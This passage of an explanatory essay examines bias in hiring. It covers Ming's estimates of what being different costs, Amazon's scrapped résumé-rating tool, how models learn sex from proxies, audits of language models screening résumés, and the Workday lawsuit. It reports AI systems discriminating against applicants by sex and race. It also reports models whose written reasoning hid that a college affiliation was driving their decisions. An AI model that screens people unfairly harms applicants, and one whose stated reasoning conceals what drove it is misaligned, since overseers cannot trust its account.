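The closest published counterpart to Ming's work is *The Missing Link?*, by Berry, Maloney and Neumark (2024). They collected the public LinkedIn profiles of current and former employees of seven companies, and used names and photographs to estimate each person's sex and ethnicity. Unlike Ming, they described their method in full and checked their estimates of who worked at each company against census data and company reports. They found "suggestive evidence of discrimination" in promotions and layoffs at some of the companies, including against black and Hispanic women. They recommend using such data to decide which employers to investigate, a more modest use than estimating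 the cost of being different over a career.

Simple counts show a similar pattern. *Women in the Workplace 2025* (2025), an annual study by LeanIn.Org and McKinsey, covers 124 organisations with about 3 million employees. According to The Persistent's *Women Still Face a ‘Broken Rung’ to Promotion*, the study found that for every 100 men promoted to manager, companies promoted 93 women and only 82 Latinas. These figures cover all industries and do not adjust for experience or performance.

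The gap is not universal. *A Brief Social-Belonging Intervention in the Workplace* followed 506 newly hired engineers at a technology firm on the American west coast for a year. Women received smaller bonuses relative to their salaries. The researchers found no gap in promotion rates, though a year is a short time to see one.

Recruiters also treat comparable programmers differently. Murciano-Goroff (*Missing Women in Tech*, 2021) combined data from a recruiting site with an analysis of candidates' open-source code, much as Gild did. Recruiters were 6.47% less likely to show interest in a woman than in a man with comparable qualifications, even when those qualifications were very strong.

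The best evidence on women's pay comes from Hired.com, a site where companies bid for engineers. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, analysed more than 110,000 candidates, who had to state the salary they wanted. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with similar résumés, and their final offers were 1.4% lower. When the site began pre-filling the typical salary for the job, both gaps disappeared, and women received no fewer offers. At least on this site, then, much of the problem was that women did not know what they could ask for.

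Ming's tax of $100,000 to $300,000 for women comes to $2,500 to $7,500 a year if spread over a 40-year career, or 2% to 6% of the $120,000 that companies on Hired.com typically offered. Roussille's 1.4% is about $1,700 a year. It leaves out missed promotions and any extra schooling women needed to build those résumés, so the true cost could well be higher. Ming's figure for women is therefore plausible in size, though her method does not establish it.

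Her figure for José is harder to support. Spread over 40 years, $500,000 to $1 million is $12,500 to $25,000 a year, or 10% to 21% of the same salary. PayScale's *The State of Wage Inequality in Tech in 2018* (2018) compared software developers with a bachelor's degree, no more than five years' experience and no management role. Black, Hispanic and Native American developers, taken together, earned 3% less than white developers, or $2,000 a year less. This comparison excludes most of the effect of missed promotions, so it probably understates the career-long gap.

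Benton Institute's *High-tech pay gap* reports a much larger estimate from the American Institute for Economic Research, which found that Hispanic workers in skilled technology jobs earned $16,353 a year less than their non-Hispanic colleagues. Over 40 years that would be about $650,000, well within Ming's range. But it is a difference between averages, and some of it may reflect age, schooling or where people live. Ming's estimate for José is close to the broad pay gap between Hispanic and other technology workers, and several times the gap between junior developers with the same level of education.

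## What did Ming warn about automated hiring, and what have Amazon's tool and later systems shown?

Ming's tax measured bias in human decisions, and she did not expect software alone to remove that bias. In a December 2018 Guardian interview, she described engineers who train a model on a mass of data and expect it to solve a problem they have not solved themselves. She argued that a company that cannot deal with its own bias will get a biased model. She also wanted hiring systems to be based on the causes of good work, not only on whatever correlates with it.

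Ming had made much of this argument before Amazon's tool became public. Domino's *Bias* (2018), a data-science company's account of one of her talks, appeared six months earlier, in April. In the talk, she described employers who expect a neural network to work out whom to hire, even though they have been hiring the wrong people all along. She asked them, "what is it you think is happening in that data set?"

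Ming said she could not build an unbiased system, because any system that acts under uncertainty has to rely on the data it has. But she did not conclude that employers should avoid software. Once people have found a solution to a human problem, machine learning can apply it cheaply to many cases.

Her talk also covered face recognition, including an early demonstration in which the software missed Uhura, the black officer in *Star Trek*. Such failures often happen because the training data has too few dark-skinned faces, and adding more photographs of them can help. Hiring is harder to fix this way, because more records from the same managers only add more of their judgements.

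### Amazon's recruiting tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) broke the story for Reuters in October 2018, drawing on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon started the project in 2014 and set up a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One source said everyone wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the best five, whom Amazon would then hire.

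The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, most of them from men. The models learned to give little weight to common technical skills, such as coding in various languages. They gave more weight to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

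By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore these terms, but could not rule out other forms of discrimination. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

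Bias was only one of the tool's faults. The headline of *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) gave discrimination against women as the reason for the closure, but Dastin's sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results close to random. Such a tool would have been useless even to an employer with no interest in fairness. The case therefore fits Ming's complaint about bias, but it fits at least as well with her complaint about engineers who hope that data will solve an unsolved problem.

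Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. According to Dastin, they looked at its recommendations but never relied on the rankings alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. Both statements can be true only if "evaluate" is read narrowly. Neither article gives the size of the penalty or identifies a woman who lost a job because of it, so the case is good evidence of how a model can go wrong, but not of how much harm this one did.

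Amazon kept a much reduced version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. One source told Dastin that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated hiring again, this time with a focus on diversity.

Ming has said that she turned down a post as chief scientist at Amazon and criticised its hiring project at the time. She repeated at least part of this story on a *Sunday Times* podcast. The programme notes, The Times' *Socos Labs' Vivienne Ming*, list "passing on a job at Amazon" and the failure of its hiring algorithm among the topics. An offer is plausible because Amazon began the project in the year Ming left Gild, where she had worked on much the same problem. But the account rests on her word, since Dastin does not mention her and no one from Amazon appears to have confirmed it.

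### How a model can learn a candidate's sex

A hiring model can favour men even if its data doesn't include applicants' sex. Suppose a company has 1,000 old résumés, 800 from men and 200 from equally good women, and that it hired 80 of the men (10%) but only 10 of the women (5%). The engineers delete names and sex from the records, then train a model to predict who got hired.

Suppose the word "women's" appears on 40 of the women's résumés and none of the men's. The company hired two of those 40 women, or 5%, compared with 88 of the other 960 applicants, or about 9%. Because applicants with the word on their résumés were hired less often, the model subtracts points for it.

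The engineers notice and delete the word. But half the men wrote "executed", compared with a fifth of the women. Even if the verb made no difference to anyone's chances, the company hired 42 of the 440 people who used it (9.5%) and 48 of the 560 who did not (8.6%), so the model now adds points for it. "Executed" is a weak clue to a candidate's sex, but a model with 50,000 terms can combine hundreds of weak clues into a good guess, even after the engineers delete one.

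This also shows that a shortage of women in the data is not enough to explain what happened at Amazon. If the company in the example had hired 10% of the women too, résumés containing "women's" would have succeeded as often as others, and the model would not have learned to penalise the word. News reports usually say that Amazon's tool preferred men because most of the résumés came from men. That can be the whole explanation only if the models scored people by their resemblance to a typical past applicant. Otherwise, women must have done worse in the records. Dastin does not say what the team counted as success, so either is possible.

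### Gild and the difference between causes and correlations

Gild did not meet Ming's later standard of asking for causes. She had defended the manga signal as a clear but inexplicable correlation, which is close to the opposite.

Her own account of what Gild found is more favourable. In a 2018 podcast from Oxford's Saïd Business School, she said that a computer science degree from Stanford modestly predicted a better software developer, but that motivation was a far stronger predictor. Social skills were less common among programmers than among salespeople, but predicted success just as well in both jobs. Technical knowledge was necessary but did not distinguish great programmers from the others.

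Motivation, unlike reading comics, is a plausible cause of good work. But Gild could not observe motivation directly, and according to the World Economic Forum, it used social media to gauge what motivated people. Even a model designed to measure a real cause of good work can therefore depend on a proxy, and this one may miss a motivated engineer who posts nothing.

Ming later sounded less confident that software could make such judgements. She told SHRM in 2022 that anyone who thinks AI can tell whether a candidate is "gritty" is mistaken. She advised employers to make hiring harder because they need time to understand candidates, whereas the makers and buyers of hiring products want to make it easier.

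Asking for causes is not enough either, because it doesn't specify which outcome they should be causes of. If a company's managers prefer men, being a man is a cause of being hired there, and a perfect causal model of the company's past decisions would include it. Such a model would lock in the managers' preference, as O'Neil warned.

Ming proposed starting with what is already known about good employees. She told SHRM that at one company with 430,000 workers, one of the best predictors of success was a willingness to do things without getting credit, such as helping on a colleague's project. This willingness correlated most strongly with a sense of purpose. These traits are better starting points than verbs on a résumé, but they are still correlations. They also describe people the company had already hired, and unrewarded help would be hard to observe in an applicant. An employer could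 get closer to a cause by hiring some applicants whom the model ranks low and comparing their work with that of other hires, though few managers would agree to do this.

### "I make glasses"

Ming's other remedy was software to show managers which traits they overvalued, such as university degrees, and which they undervalued. "I don't build AI," she said in 2016, when she was working on such tools. "I make glasses." The manager whose female hires all had PhDs, while his male hires had a mixture of degrees, is the kind of case she had in mind. He presumably had no rule about women and doctorates, and might have seen the pattern only when someone laid out his decisions together.

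Such a tool doesn't need to predict anything about candidates, so it avoids much of what went wrong at Amazon. But it needs records of the people the manager rejected. If every woman who applied had a PhD, his hires would look the same even if he were unbiased. Records showing that he turned down women with master's degrees while hiring men with them would be much stronger evidence of bias.

The remedy works only if somebody acts on what the glasses reveal. A manager may explain each decision away, or agree and change nothing.

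### Language models that read résumés

Amazon had to train its models on its own records. An employer can now ask a general language model, trained on an enormous amount of text by people outside the company, to score or rank résumés. Researchers have tested such models with résumé audits.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington found that three language models strongly favored white men. They used more than 500 résumés, more than 500 job descriptions and 120 names, across nine occupations. The models turn each text into a long list of numbers, and résumés are then ranked by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. White-associated names had a statistically significant lead in 85% of the tests and black-associated names in 9%. Men's names had such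 a lead in 52% and women's in 11%. The 85% is a share of tests, not a white applicant's chance of beating a black one, and a lead could be small.

Chat models, which read a résumé and write an assessment, have given different results. Jiafu An and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), had five of them score about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while black men received lower scores than white men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The effect on one application is small, but an employer using such a model to screen a million applicants would apply the same bias to all of them.

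In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that language models favoured women and black candidates. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a real company's description of its culture and a demand to be highly selective, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared despite such instructions. The models also treated candidates differently when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it. Amazon's tool had the same problem with proxies, but its bias ran in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by altering the models' internal representations of race and sex.

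Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the numbers may not hold for those in use today. The more lasting result is that the studies found bias in different directions, so an employer cannot guess which group a given tool will favour and has to test it for the job in question. Ming warned that a company with a bias problem would get a biased model. That is true of a model trained on the company's own decisions, but a company that has always hired fairly can still acquire a bias by using a bought-in language model.

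### Whether recruiters correct the software

Employers often reply that a person makes the final decision, as at Amazon, where recruiters reportedly looked at the tool's rankings but didn't rely on them alone. Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by asking 528 people to choose among candidates for various jobs, some with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases, whichever group it was.

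The experiment also offers modest support for Ming's glasses. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. But they were online volunteers with no stake in the outcome, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might assess candidates more carefully.

Ming has since reported similar behaviour among Berkeley students. UC San Diego's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof*, an interview about her 2026 book, describes an experiment that gave small groups an hour to make ten forecasts, such as the price of oil in six months. Many students asked a chatbot and submitted its answer. About 10% argued with it and explored why they might be wrong, and they did better than the best people or the best models working alone. When Ming's team altered a small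 model to respond with questions instead of answers, twice as many students worked this way, although they hated it.

The result suggests a design for hiring tools close to Ming's earlier advice, though forecasting oil prices differs from choosing an engineer. Hiring software could prompt recruiters to explain why they prefer one candidate, or what would change their minds, before it shows any ranking. That would take longer, as Ming wanted, but most buyers pay for these tools to save time.

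Her recent comments on hiring are mostly about what employers should look for. In *Robot-Proof*, according to the website AI Directory, she argues that schools and employers should put more weight on flexibility, empathy and creative thinking as AI takes over routine work. These qualities are at least as hard to measure as grit, so her objection would also apply if an employer followed her advice by using software to score empathy.

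### Shared software and the Workday case

Amazon's tool could affect only people who wanted to work at Amazon, but many employers now buy their hiring software from the same few suppliers. A study by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, described in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), found that shared algorithms can reject the same applicants repeatedly, with "clear racial disparities".

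Suppose ten employers each reject half their applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use one algorithm with the same settings, half will be. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would miss the effect of sharing an algorithm.

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says something like this happened to him. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

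In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. Under that theory, a supplier could be liable for its software along with the companies that use it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

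The case also eases a problem that Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, described to Dastin in 2018. She thought suing over automated hiring would be very hard because candidates might never know that an employer had used it. Mobley could infer its use from the pattern of his rejections, and a lawsuit can force a supplier to disclose records that no applicant could obtain alone.

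The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and imposes duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but a July 2026 amendment postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Since 2023, New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, and an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. At the federal level, however, President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs such as Mobley.
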